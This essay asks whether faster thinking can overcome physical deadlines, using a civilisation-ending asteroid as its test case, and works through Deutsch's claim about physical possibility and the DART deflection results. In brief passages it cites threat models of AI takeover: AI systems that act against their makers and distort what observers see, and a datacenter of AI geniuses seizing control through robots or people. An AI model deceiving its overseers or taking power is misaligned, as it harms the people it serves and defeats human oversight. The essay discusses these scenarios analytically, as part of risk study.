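# Can intelligence overcome physical limits on threats? Asteroids, fast civilisations and the comparison with AI

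## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

Writers on the future and on AI safety have long argued about how far intelligence can make up for a shortage of resources such as time, energy, materials or opportunities to experiment. They often imagine civilisations whose members think much faster than we do. A physical threat with a deadline, such as an asteroid on course for Earth, is a hard test of the idea because the deadline is fixed however clever the defenders are. No one author seems to have set out the asteroid version in full. The physicist David Deutsch supplies one part, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the futures researcher Anders Sandberg supply others. Some of the best-known stories about fast minds come from the AI-safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Andrew Critch.

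### An asteroid, ten years away

In one hypothetical case, an asteroid big enough to end a civilisation will hit Earth in ten years. Earth's inhabitants are like us except that they think a thousand times faster. Nothing else has sped up, so steel melts, cement sets and rockets coast at the rates we know.

The ten years between discovery and impact are the *lead time*. The *speed-up factor*, *k*, is how many times faster than a human a mind does the same thinking, which here is 1,000. *Subjective time* is time measured by the amount of thinking done, so one calendar year at *k* = 1,000 holds 1,000 subjective years. The inhabitants still have only ten calendar years before impact, but that gives them 10,000 subjective years to consider their asteroid, about twice as long as people have kept written records.

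Both counts are correct, and the puzzle is which one to use for which purpose. Sandberg (2018) begins *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the effects of faster computing, by remarking that nothing would change if everything sped up equally. Speed matters only when one process gains on another. He adds that it is often important for one event to happen before another. Here, a successful defence has to happen before the impact.

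A defence involves four tasks: foreseeing that such objects strike planets, detecting this one and working out its path, deciding on a response, and carrying it out.

Foreseeing a threat is mostly thinking, but it also requires data. In remarks reported by the Lifeboat Foundation, Bostrom says that past craters give hard statistics on impacts and that telescopes let us study the objects themselves. A fast mind could calculate the statistics from the craters very quickly, but somebody would still have to find the craters.

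Detection is more mixed, because computing an orbit from a set of sightings takes only thought, but the sightings depend on light that thinking faster can't hurry. Sandberg points out that the world is dim and noisy to a fast sensor, since less light lands in each shorter interval. At *k* = 1,000, a subjective hour lasts 3.6 seconds, so a telescope gathers only 3.6 seconds' worth of light in it. An astronomer who wants a full hour's exposure must wait nearly six subjective weeks. Radar is also slow, since an echo from an object as far away as the Sun takes about 17 minutes to return, or eleven and a half subjective days. The essay *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* makes the general point that the speed of light is the same for everyone, but its subjective speed depends on how fast one thinks.

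Faster thinking speeds up decision-making the most. Suppose human governments would need a year of argument to settle on a plan. If everyone involved thought a thousand times faster, and nobody had to wait for new measurements, the same argument would take less than nine hours.

Deflecting an asteroid means giving it a *delta-v*, a change in velocity that alters its path as required. The size of the change needed depends heavily on how early it is made. Someone has to build the hardware, launch it and get it to the asteroid. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop past the human level, includes such physical constraints among the limits on any superintelligence. Building things takes time, energy and other resources, and experiments that can't be simulated precisely enough have to run in real time.

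### Thinking time and acting time

Most real tasks include both *thinking time*, which shrinks when minds speed up, and *acting time*, which is set by building, travel, growth or waiting. Suppose a deflection mission takes ordinary humans eight years, with four for design and deliberation and four for construction and flight. At *k* = 1,000, the first four years shrink to about a day and a half, but the mission still takes just over four years. Raising *k* to a million would save only about another day and a half.

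Speed then decides the outcome only for some lead times. With three years' warning both civilisations die, since neither can build and fly the mission in three years. With five years' warning the fast one lives and the slow one does not. With ten years' warning, as in the opening case, both succeed, and the thousandfold advantage makes no difference to whether anybody survives. (It might still buy a second attempt, or a better-checked first one.)

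That result rests on the big assumption that the plan is fixed. The four years of construction and flight are for a particular rocket on a particular route, and people with thousands of subjective years to spare would presumably look for another. They might adapt a rocket already on the pad. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar point about AI and science in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects the outside world to limit intelligence heavily at first, and expects intelligence to get round many of the obstacles over time, though never round physical law. One of his examples is a shortage of data in particle physics, which a bigger accelerator might relieve. But the accelerator would take time to build, and a solution like this may take too long when there is a deadline.

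Fast thinking can help in two ways. It cuts the thinking time of a given plan, and that saving is easy to calculate. It may also lead to a plan with less acting time, but how often that happens is much harder to estimate, and most of the disagreement is about this second effect.

### Faster minds and better minds

The inhabitants in the example are fast but otherwise ordinary. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls this kind of mind a *speed superintelligence*. Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry, *Speed superintelligence*, summarises the book's definition as a mind that can do whatever a typical human mind can do, only much faster. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*). Bostrom also describes a collective form, made of many smaller intellects working together. *Superintelligence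 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares the three forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones.

Bostrom's simplest example of the fast kind of superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular brain, running on fast hardware. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes the passage where Bostrom gives figures. At ten thousand times human speed, the emulation writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. The arithmetic is right if the work consists of thinking. The passage also describes a falling teacup that, to the emulation, seems to take hours to reach the carpet. This is an *intuition pump*, a thought experiment built to make a conclusion feel natural, whether or not the experiment justifies it. The teacup helps readers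 feel how much time a fast mind has, but it is less helpful for judging whether that mind could catch the cup.

Extra speed and extra quality would help with different parts of the asteroid problem. Speed shortens the thinking, while quality might reveal a method that humans would never find, even with ten thousand years to try, and that might need less building. Bostrom sees less of a difference between them, according to *Superintelligence 5*. Each form is good at different tasks directly, but each could eventually produce the others, so all have the same *indirect reach*. Fast minds could in principle spend some of their subjective millennia designing better ones. This argument doesn't specify how long that would take, though, and if the better minds need new hardware, manufacturing it would use up part of the same ten years.

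### Intelligence, knowledge and physical power

Popular arguments tend to confuse three things. *Intelligence* is the ability to work things out, *knowledge* is what has already been worked out or observed, and *physical power* is command of enough energy, material and machinery to change the world as intended. Each can exist without the others. Stone Age people may have been as intelligent as we are, but they had no theory of orbits and no rockets. A textbook on celestial mechanics contains the theory but can't reason or move anything. The asteroid has more energy than any weapon but no intelligence.

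Bostrom writes in *Existential Risks* (2002) that before the middle of the twentieth century there were probably no significant existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, apart from a very rare asteroid or comet impact. He adds that there were none that people could do anything about. Knowledge and machinery had changed a great deal over the preceding centuries, though human brains had changed little.

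Writers disagree about how tightly intelligence, knowledge and power are linked. Bostrom (2009) sees a strong link. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, he says that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how quickly civilisation develops, because every invention has to pass through a human mind first. On that view, more intelligence brings knowledge, and knowledge brings power, after some delay. Amodei prefers the economist's picture of several inputs, any of which can run short. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, is further still from Bostrom's view. On his blog The Technium, he coined the word "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that intelligence alone can solve problems.

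These positions are closer than they sound. Every rocket began as an idea, so ideas can determine how fast a civilisation advances over centuries, even though this year's supply of rockets depends on factories. With an asteroid ten years away, the main problem is the delay between having an idea and building the machine.

The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a popular introduction to the subject, gives an example of intelligence without physical power. Humans dominate lions, but one human alone among lions, with no materials to build anything, gets torn apart. The FAQ raises this as an objection to its own argument that a single superintelligent machine would be dangerous, and replies that the machine would have all of human civilisation and technology around it to manipulate. The FAQ thus accepts that a brilliant mind needs physical power from somewhere, and claims only that the machine could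 get some from people and their technology.

### Two meanings of "fast"

"Fast civilisation" can mean two things. A *fast-thinking civilisation* is one whose members think many times faster than humans while the physical processes around them run at their usual speed. A *fast-progressing civilisation* gains knowledge and technology quickly in calendar time, however fast its members think. Humanity progressed fast in the twentieth century. The first Moon landing came sixty-six years after the first powered aeroplane flight, although people thought no faster than their grandparents had. Philosophers thinking at *k* = 1,000 but without any instruments could fill libraries with their writing and still develop no technology.

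An argument can easily slide from the first meaning to the second. The *Superintelligence FAQ* imagines an AI as able as Einstein that makes one revolutionary breakthrough every five years, then moves it to a computer two hundred times faster. The AI has the same thoughts two hundred times sooner, so it makes a breakthrough every week (more precisely, every nine days). This may be roughly right for a theorist with a pencil, but it is wrong for someone developing a rocket engine, because each version has to be fired on a test stand for as long as engines burn. Getting from faster thoughts to faster breakthroughs requires the extra premise that breakthroughs consist of thoughts, which the example introduces by choosing Einstein.

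Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months of calendar time. Faster minds could contribute to that speed-up, and so could a very large number of minds working at once.

The difference between a fast-progressing civilisation and a fast-thinking one matters in practice when an asteroid is approaching. The fast-progressing civilisation may already have heavy rockets and a good survey of the sky when the warning comes, because it developed them earlier for other reasons. The fast-thinking one may have only the rockets and surveys we have now, plus a great deal of time to think about the problem.

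### Threats that react

An asteroid is an *indifferent threat*, meaning that it does not react to defences. A *responsive threat*, such as a hostile army or a computer hacker, reacts to them and may hide, strike early or attack the defences first.

Responding faster to an indifferent threat tends to help up to a threshold and then much less, because the threat does not speed up in response. Sandberg's examples fit this well. Japan's earthquake warning system can stop trains before the shock arrives because detection, transmission and reaction together became quick enough. An airbag's control unit must fire the airbag within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. Dedicated electronics could do that by the early 1970s, and faster chips since then have mostly allowed more sophisticated decisions.

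There may be no such threshold against an opponent. Sandberg notes that in some financial markets whoever reacts first can take the whole gain, so rivals have a reason to keep buying speed even at a cost. Genewein and colleagues expect something similar in cyber-defence, where cheaper AI gives both attackers and defenders a reason to use far more of it. A thousandfold lead matters a lot only if the other side can't soon buy the same machines.

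A threat that can react to people can also make the evidence about it misleading. Astronomers can track an asteroid for years and trust that it isn't behaving differently because they are watching. In the discussion under *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the danger of smarter-than-human AI, one commenter says that crash tests work because the cars on the road are nearly exact copies of the cars tested. Another points out that the situation would be different if AI systems were acting against their makers, because whether people saw a problem would then be closely tied to whether a takeover was going to succeed.

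### Two uses of one argument

Writing on AI safety uses this reasoning in two opposite ways. In the hopeful version, advanced AI works out how to protect us from physical dangers we could not handle alone. In a 2009 essay, Bostrom expects a superintelligence to develop all sorts of possible technologies quickly, but calls it an open question whether the results would be good or bad for us. BBVA OpenMind's *Technological Wild Cards* discusses asteroids and supervolcanoes alongside newer, human-made dangers, and predicts that future technology will bring powerful solutions as well as risks.

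In the other use, humanity is the slow party. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), asks what a national security adviser should make of a new "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He puts their speed at ten to a hundred times ours in one place and hundreds of times in another, then settles on ten cognitive actions for each of ours. Amodei thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

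Anyone who thinks the time needed to act reduces the advantage of speed against an asteroid needs to explain why it would not also reduce an AI's advantage against us, and vice versa. The two cases may still differ. Amodei answers the objection that his AI geniuses have no bodies by saying they could take control of existing robots and self-driving cars, or get people to act for them, whereas a defence against an asteroid might have to build its rocket first.

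## Deutsch's claim that knowledge can achieve whatever physics allows

David Deutsch makes the boldest case that, with enough knowledge, people could build such a rocket or find a way to do without it. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can bring about any physical change that the laws of nature allow, provided they know how, and asteroids are among his examples. In extracts collected in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, a set of published reading notes, he puts the chance of a major impact at one in 250,000 a year. He adds that the next such object is already heading for us, with nothing to stop it "except human knowledge". Knowledge alone can't deflect an asteroid, so much depends on how Deutsch explains the step from knowing how to do something to doing it.

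### The argument, premise by premise

According to Deutsch, every physical transformation is either impossible, because the laws of nature forbid it, or achievable given the right knowledge. He calls this the "momentous dichotomy", and *Book Review*, an online summary of the book, quotes the central passage in full. A physical transformation is a change of matter from one state to another, such as turning ore into steel or moving an asteroid from a dangerous path to a safe one. Deutsch applies his claim to any transformation "to be performed in a given time with given resources", so the book's version already allows for deadlines.

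The argument works by contradiction. Suppose that no law forbids some transformation, and yet no technology could ever achieve it, whatever anybody knew.

1. The permanent failure would then be a regularity in nature, and people could test it by trying.
2. All regularities in nature have explanations.
3. The explanation of this one would be a law of nature, or would follow from one.
4. So a law would forbid the transformation after all, which contradicts the starting assumption.

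The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Someone who thinks that a few regularities hold for no further reason can reject that premise, and the argument with it. Premise 1 is easier to overlook, but it is also restrictive, because it covers only what must fail whatever anyone knows. For example, probably nobody will ever build a full-size copy of Paris on the Moon, but that is not evidence that a law of nature forbids it.

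Deutsch (2012) spells out this restriction in *Constructor Theory*, which proposes rewriting physics as a set of statements about which transformations can be caused and which can't. He writes that it may be an accident if nothing ever performs a possible task well. The task also remains possible if the obstacle is "parochial", meaning that we lack the knowledge or the wealth. An obstacle would count as a law only if it had to remain regardless of what anyone learned.

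Calling a task possible therefore implies very little about what will happen. Chiara Marletto points out in *Constructor Theory of Probability* (2015) that a task can be possible even if nobody ever builds the device for it or supplies the device with the right materials. In *Constructor theory of time* (2025), Deutsch and Marletto add that the specification of a task doesn't include how long it takes, so the later theory omits the "given time" that the book included. Deutsch and Marletto do show how to define timers within the theory, so one could presumably restore a deadline as an extra condition.

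In *About Whether Solutions in General Are Possible*, a short piece from before the book, Deutsch (2007) denies that the laws of physics contain any "anthropocentric spite" that would let human improvement go only so far. He means to rule out a ceiling on progress, but he doesn't promise that a solution will come by any particular date.

### Is it a trick of definition?

The writer and podcast host Sam Harris put two objections to Deutsch in a conversation published as *Surviving the Cosmos* (Harris, 2016). He first asked whether the dichotomy is just a clever tautology, like the ontological argument for the existence of God. That argument defines God as the most perfect possible being, adds that existing is more perfect than not existing, and concludes that God exists. Harris said the same reasoning would prove the existence of the most perfect possible chocolate mousse. He granted that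 Deutsch's argument has a different structure, but worried that it too might be deriving a fact about the world from words alone.

Deutsch replied that the ontological argument relies on hidden assumptions, such as that perfection entails existence, whereas his own argument explains something. He said that if the dichotomy were false, either the laws of nature would not be explanatory or something supernatural would be in control. He accepted that he couldn't prove the dichotomy.

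I think this answers the charge of trickery. Deutsch openly assumes that the world contains no unexplained barriers, and a tautology wouldn't need an assumption about the world. But someone who doubts the assumption learns only that Deutsch would find its denial unacceptable.

Harris is right if "the right knowledge" means whatever knowledge would do the job, because the claim is then true by definition. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay sympathetic to Deutsch, admits that the claim seems like a tautology when put this way, but says its content is that there are no barriers to knowledge. *Book Review* similarly defends the claim by saying that, for Deutsch, no knowledge is off limits to humans in the way that trigonometry is off limits to chimpanzees.

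Deutsch's claim that humans can in principle explain everything is separate and needs its own support. He bases it on the universality of computation, the principle that any general-purpose computer with the right program can process information in any way that another can, and he counts the brain as such a computer. Fourmilab agrees with the claim in its favourable 2011 review, saying that humans can succeed either by persisting or by building instruments, computers and perhaps cleverer descendants to help. The science writer John Horgan is less sure, though he recalls in Scientific American's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* that he gave the book a rave review in *The Wall Street Journal*. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, he cites the astronomer Martin Rees's remark that chimps can't grasp quantum mechanics and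 adds that most humans can't either. He writes that physicists embraced the theory because it works, not because it makes sense.

Asteroid defence doesn't depend much on who wins this dispute, since people already understand orbits and rockets. Deutsch's own exceptions matter more. He told Harris that universal computers can still differ in memory and speed, and Harris went on to ask about minds a million times faster than ours. A mind that could eventually understand anything might still be too slow to understand something in time.

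### Two surgeons on an island

Harris's other objection was a thought experiment in which he and Deutsch are on an island with a friend who develops appendicitis. Both are competent surgeons and know everything about removing an appendix, but they have no tools, and everything on the island has the consistency of soft cheese. The friend dies, even though no law of nature forbids appendectomies and the surgeons have the knowledge to perform one. This looks like the third possibility that Deutsch had ruled out.

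Deutsch immediately conceded that such gaps exist and said "they're all laws of nature". If the island has no metal, it may well be that no knowledge could turn what is there into surgical instruments. In his own, clearer example, we can't reach the nearest star (a little over four light years away) within a year because of the speed of light and where we happen to be. If we lived close enough, we could get there in that time.

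Deutsch contrasted these cases with a supposed inability ever to leave the solar system. A barrier like that would require some new constant of nature, he said, perhaps a limit of a thousand astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). He later explained that his general claim is about converting some matter into other matter, not about saving a life with an island's resources or reaching a distant planet in a certain time. His example is a cube of nearly empty space as big as the solar system. He says, without giving a timetable, that a programmable machine sent there could sweep up the stray hydrogen, transmute it into heavier elements, build a space station and eventually populate it.

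Deutsch treats a shortage of metal differently in these replies. When he says the gaps are all laws of nature, he counts a task blocked by the shortage as forbidden by those laws, as the book's wording about time and resources suggests. He leaves the shortage out when he says his claim isn't about islands, which fits the 2012 paper, where lack of wealth doesn't make a task impossible.

The two treatments are compatible as long as we specify the task. Removing an appendix is possible, but removing one using only soft cheese is not. Deutsch himself specifies the task when he discusses turning hydrogen into gold. By Einstein's relation between mass and energy, turning a mass *m* of hydrogen into a larger mass *M* of gold takes at least (*M* − *m*)*c*² of energy, where *c* is the speed of light. Making one gram of gold from half a gram of hydrogen therefore takes at least 45 trillion joules or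 so, about the output of a large power station over half a day. The same goal is an impossible task for anyone with less energy than that, but may be a possible one for anyone with enough.

The star and the island still differ in how we know that the task is impossible. For the star, a distance and a speed are enough to show it, and nothing anyone could build on Earth would change that. To show that the friend must die, we would have to rule out every way of using what is on the island to save them. Harris can stipulate that none would work, because he made the island up. In a real emergency nobody can stipulate this, and people who say "there is no way" may only mean that they haven't thought of one.

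### Three things "possible" can mean

Deutsch's concession makes it necessary to separate three claims that his slogan runs together:

- A change is *possible in principle* if no law of nature forbids it, given suitable materials and as much time as it takes.
- It is *possible with the resources at hand* if the people who want it can get there from what they actually have, however many steps and years they need.
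- It is *possible before a given date* if they can get there from what they have by then.

Anything possible before a given date is also possible with the resources at hand, and so possible in principle. The reverse doesn't hold, since appendectomies are possible in principle but not with the resources on Harris's island.

Deutsch calls a task "pharaonic" if it includes getting hold of the resources, after the pharaoh in the Bible who ordered the Israelite slaves to find their own materials for making bricks. He accepts that whether such a task is possible depends partly on local conditions, but he thinks shortages are rarely the problem for a whole planet. According to Quillette's *The Unconstrained Vision of David Deutsch* (2019), he said in a 2007 talk that resources are always plentiful and knowledge is scarce, because a culture can exploit only the materials it knows how to use. Uranium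 ore was just rock until people learned to get energy out of it. The argument is persuasive on a timescale of centuries, and it closes much of the gap between what is possible in principle and what is possible with a planet's resources, but it doesn't tell us how long it takes to turn raw materials into usable resources.

Deutsch also told Harris that creating knowledge takes effort but applying it is automatic. Once somebody had invented clothes, they kept people warm without further effort, and a modern water supply delivers water without anyone carrying pots. But somebody has to lay the pipes first. That work is acting time, and a first mission to an asteroid consists largely of similar groundwork. Deutsch expects the problem to shrink with *universal constructors*, machines that people could program to make anything that can be made. He writes that wealth would then consist almost entirely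 of knowledge. Nobody has such a machine, and it would also need time to run.

Deutsch's dichotomy also takes "the right knowledge" as given, so it doesn't address whether anyone will find a plan that physics allows. A fast-thinking civilisation's advantage lies mainly in finding a good plan while there is still time to carry it out.

### Ten years, one year, one week

Suppose astronomers find the civilisation-ending asteroid from the opening example ten years before impact. Deflecting it is possible in principle. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Asteroid Deflection* describes one method, putting a plasma engine on the surface to push for a year or longer, and stresses that we need enough early warning. Earth has metal, fuel, factories and launch sites, so the resources at hand may well be enough, depending on the asteroid's size. There may also be enough time, since the eight-year mission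 imagined earlier would fit. Deutsch's picture works well in this case because there is time to turn a good idea into a machine, and a civilisation that fails may have failed because nobody had the idea.

A one-year warning changes neither the laws of nature nor the planet's stock of metal, but it rules out most of the plans. An engine that must push for a year would have to be on the asteroid already. The eight-year mission would still take four years even if the thinking took no time. The asteroid would also need a larger push, because a late change of course has less time to carry it clear, so equipment that would have been adequate nine years earlier may no longer be. Whether adapting a nearly finished rocket would be enough depends on the particular rocket and asteroid, so it can't be deduced from the dichotomy. A follower of Deutsch can say that the rescue hasn't been shown to be impossible,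 and a sceptic can reply that nobody has produced a plan shown to work.

With one week's warning, an asteroid closing at 20 kilometres a second is about 12 million kilometres away, some thirty times as far as the Moon. Light covers that distance in forty seconds, so the speed of light, which rules out reaching the nearest star in a year, doesn't rule out reaching this asteroid in a week. A civilisation with powerful interceptors already in space might still save itself. We would almost certainly fail, because we couldn't build and launch such a defence in seven days.

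Planetary-defence specialists have rehearsed a milder version of this failure. TechCentral describes an exercise in which an imaginary asteroid, perhaps 670 metres across, was heading for central Europe and could have endangered a million people. The participants looked for a way to stop it and soon decided that it was too late. Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, said that "we basically had to take the hit". The participants weren't claiming that asteroid deflection is impossible in principle.

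If an asteroid can't be deflected, knowledge may still save lives through other tasks, such as evacuation. The time needed to evacuate a region depends on roads and transport rather than rockets. Evacuation would help far less against an asteroid big enough to end a civilisation, though shelters and stored food might save some people. Deutsch's dichotomy applies to each of these tasks separately, so being unable to deflect the asteroid doesn't determine whether anyone can survive.

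### Does the claim still say anything?

A critic can fairly object that the claim becomes weaker once it includes dates and resources. The original argument was about regularities, things that would fail every time whatever anyone knew. One asteroid arriving on one day isn't a regularity. The failure to stop it follows from the laws of nature together with where the rockets happened to be. If that makes stopping it "forbidden by the laws of nature", then so is catching a train that left an hour ago. The remaining claim is close to a logical truth. Either some series of actions, starting from the present situation, gets the asteroid out of the way in time, or none does, and if one does, people who know it and carry it out will succeed.

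The word "knowledge" can stretch as well. In *The Bright Side*, Deutsch writes that when we try to improve things and fail, it is always because "we did not know enough, in time". His claim includes the deadline, so if an asteroid were a week away, he could say that the fatal ignorance lay decades earlier, when people might have surveyed the sky and built interceptors. If they had known about the danger but preferred to spend the money on something else, he could still call that ignorance of what was worth doing, because he counts moral knowledge among the things that decide which transformations happen. It is then hard to imagine a failure that wouldn't count as a lack of knowledge.

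In his *Physics Today* review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Howard Barnum (2012) summarises Deutsch's argument as a single step from the claim that all regularities in nature have explanations to the conclusion that problems are solvable. He calls Deutsch's conclusions "often sweeping" and thinks that Deutsch's fallibilism, the view that even our best theories may be false, undermines some of his claims about quantum physics. Barnum doesn't use this point to criticise the dichotomy, but if our best theories may be false, our list of what nature forbids may be false too, so we can't always tell whether a task is possible. According to *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a LessWrong discussion of one of his talks, Deutsch's optimism "doesn't terribly help with existential risks".

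Deutsch's defenders have a good answer to part of this, which is that the dichotomy changes what somebody has to show before declaring a task hopeless. In *Constructor Theory* he compares two explanations of why a perpetual motion machine won't work: it would violate a conservation law, or a certain axle exerts too little torque on a wheel. Both may be true, but an inventor who hears only about the axle will try a new axle. Similarly, "the rocket won't be ready" rules out one plan and leaves open whether there is another, whereas the speed of light rules out every plan for reaching the nearest star this year. Deutsch adds that people once argued in the same way about whether aeroplanes and nuclear power were possible, and that such disputes have relied more on intuition than on science.

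So the dichotomy is a sound reason to keep looking for a plan, and Deutsch goes further and treats rapid progress as the best protection of all. But when there is a deadline, each month of searching uses up lead time, and the engineers looking for a better method may be the same people who would otherwise be building the one they have. They can probably do both if they have ten years, but with only one they may have to choose. Knowing that physics allows a better plan isn't enough for them to decide whether to wait for it.

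## How much warning and how much force an asteroid demands

Waiting for a better plan to deflect an asteroid means having to push it harder. The size of the push is fairly easy to estimate with a short calculation, and since 2022 there has been a real deflection to compare it with.

### Making an asteroid late

With years of warning, it is easier to change when an asteroid arrives than to push it to one side. Earth and the asteroid collide only if they reach the same point at the same time. Earth is 12,742 kilometres wide and travels round the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so it moves by its own width in about seven minutes. In the simplest geometry, an asteroid heading for the centre of the planet will miss if it arrives three and a half minutes early or late.

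A tiny push can produce that delay because its effect grows with every lap of the Sun. Suppose a spacecraft nudges the asteroid forwards, raising its speed *v* by a small delta-v, written Δ*v*. The asteroid moves into a slightly wider orbit, which takes longer to complete, so the forward push makes it late. For a nearly circular orbit, the steps are:

1. The extra energy widens the orbit by a fraction 2Δ*v*/*v*.
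2. By Kepler's third law, the time for one lap grows as the 3/2 power of the orbit's size, so it lengthens by a fraction 3Δ*v*/*v*.
3. After a time *t*, the asteroid has therefore fallen behind its old position by a distance of about 3Δ*v* × *t*.
4. To miss, it must fall behind by at least Earth's radius *R*, which gives Δ*v* ≈ *R*/3*t*.

With *R* at 6,371 kilometres and *t* at one year (31.6 million seconds), the required change in speed is 6.7 centimetres a second. The usual rule of thumb rounds this up to 7 centimetres a second and divides it by the number of years left, so ten years before impact, 7 millimetres a second is enough. A backward push works equally well and makes the asteroid arrive early.

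The years left are those between the push and the impact, so they exclude time spent preparing. In the earlier example of an eight-year mission and a ten-year warning, ordinary humans would reach the asteroid with two years left and need to change its velocity by 3.5 centimetres a second. The thousandfold thinkers, who skip four years of design, would have six years left and need a third of that change.

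This rule is approximate. Earth's gravity pulls in objects that would otherwise have just missed, which widens the target by about a fifth for an asteroid striking at 20 kilometres a second. The push needed also depends on the shape of the asteroid's orbit, which is often far from circular, and on the angle at which it crosses Earth's path. In *Understanding What it Takes to Divert Asteroids*, the former astronaut Ed Lu (2019) describes a study he did with the astronomer Sarah Greenstreet and others. It found that some asteroids need ten times the median push and others a tenth of it. A close pass by Earth before the final approach can also magnify a small nudge into a large change of course.

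The rule fails when less than about half an orbit remains, because the delay has no time to build up. The defenders then have to push the asteroid sideways by one Earth radius in the time left. With one week to go, that takes a sideways speed of more than 10 metres a second, about 150 times the one-year figure.

### What DART did

NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) was a *kinetic impactor*, a spacecraft that deflects an asteroid by hitting it. On 26 September 2022 the spacecraft, which weighed about 580 kilograms and carried no explosives, steered itself into Dimorphos at about 6 kilometres a second. Dimorphos is 151 metres across and orbits a larger asteroid called Didymos. Neither was a danger to Earth. NASA chose a moon because the result would be easy to measure. The effect of such a small impact on a path round the Sun would take years to become noticeable, but Dimorphos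 went round Didymos every 11 hours and 55 minutes, and telescopes on the ground could time its orbits.

Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich (2023), in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact*, report that the impact shortened Dimorphos's orbital period by 33 minutes, give or take a minute. The forecast was about 7 minutes if Dimorphos simply absorbed the spacecraft's momentum. The period fell by 4.6 per cent, so by the factor of three in the deflection rule, the speed changed by a third of that percentage. Dimorphos had been moving at a little over 17 centimetres a second, so its speed changed by about 2.7 millimetres a second.

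Much of the extra push came from debris. Rock flying backwards out of the crater drives the asteroid forwards, much as exhaust drives a rocket. *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos* (2023) defines the *momentum enhancement factor*, β, as the momentum the asteroid gains divided by the momentum the spacecraft brought, measured along the direction of the debris's net momentum. A β of 1 means the debris added nothing, and a β above 2 means it contributed more than the spacecraft.

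Nobody could predict β closely. *Predictions for the Dynamical States of the Didymos System* (2022), written before the impact, cites simulations that put it anywhere from 1 to 5. Even after the impact, the estimate depended on Dimorphos's density, which nobody had measured. *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) gives values from 2.2 to 4.9 for densities between 1,500 and 3,300 kilograms per cubic metre.

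Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, built a model of the debris cloud that reproduced images from the Hubble telescope and a small companion spacecraft, then added up the momentum of the pieces. They got a β of 2.13 ± 0.19 and inferred a density of about 1,435 kilograms per cubic metre. In their most representative reconstruction, debris moving faster than a metre a second made up only 4 per cent of the ejected mass but supplied 71 per cent of the added push.

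A β of about 2 would have raised the forecast of 7 minutes to only about 15. On these figures, the rest of the gap between forecast and result arose because Dimorphos was roughly half as heavy as expected. DART's success was therefore partly due to its light target, and the same spacecraft would have had less effect on a solid rock of the same size.

Measurements by the European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft should independently show whether the density that Song and colleagues inferred is right. Hera reached the pair in November 2026 after travelling for more than two years. Its first images show that the impact flattened one face of Dimorphos into a crater the size of a stadium, while other regions look unchanged (ESA NEO Coordination Centre, *Newsletter December 2026*, 2026). Dimorphos is also tumbling, and hundreds of boulders are circling the two asteroids (Greenwood, *First Images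 Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission*, 2026).

### Counting in DARTs

Figures from Song and colleagues and ESA give Dimorphos a mass of about 2.6 billion kilograms. Changing its speed by 2.7 millimetres a second took about 7 million kilogram-metres per second of momentum. That total, which includes the momentum from debris thrown off by the impact, is used here as a unit called "one DART". The table applies the rule of thumb to spherical asteroids with a density of 2,000 kilograms per cubic metre.

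| Diameter | Mass | Push needed ten years before impact | Push needed one year before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 m | 2.9 million tonnes | 3 DARTs | 30 DARTs |
| 1 km | 1 billion tonnes | 1,000 DARTs | 10,000 DARTs |
| 10 km | 1 trillion tonnes | 1 million DARTs | 10 million DARTs |

The push needed to deflect an asteroid depends far more on its size than on the warning time. An asteroid ten times as wide is a thousand times as heavy, while ten times the warning reduces the push only tenfold. Even with a century's warning, deflecting a 10-kilometre asteroid would take 100,000 spacecraft like DART.

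These are multiples of momentum, and DART was a small spacecraft. A ten-tonne impactor arriving at 10 kilometres a second, with a β of 2, would deliver as much momentum as nearly 30 DARTs. One such impactor could in principle deflect the 140-metre asteroid a year before impact. The kilometre-wide asteroid would take about 35 of them ten years before impact, which would be an enormous but imaginable programme. The 10-kilometre asteroid would take about 35,000.

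Loose rock needs a speed of about 7 centimetres a second to escape the smaller asteroid's gravity, the same as the change in speed needed to deflect the asteroid with one year left. A blow that hard could well break the asteroid apart, and some of the pieces might still hit Earth. Acting early therefore reduces the risk of shattering it as well as the size of the rocket needed.

### Bombs and gravity

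Specialists have long looked to nuclear explosives for deflecting anything much bigger than Dimorphos. Ahrens and Harris (1992), in *Deflection and fragmentation of near-Earth asteroids*, concluded that impacts could divert bodies about 100 metres across, and that nuclear explosions seemed the only practical way to move larger ones. The table suggests they slightly underestimated what impactors can do, at least when there is plenty of warning and money.

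In a *standoff* explosion, the bomb goes off some way from the asteroid. Radiation vaporises a thin layer of the surface facing the bomb, and the recoil from the escaping vapour pushes the asteroid the other way. *The Deflector Selector* (Nesvold, Greenberg and colleagues, 2018) uses a model in which the best distance above the surface is about 0.4 of the asteroid's radius, or 200 metres for an asteroid a kilometre wide. A standoff explosion is less likely to break up the asteroid than a blast on the surface, because it spreads the push over a whole face.

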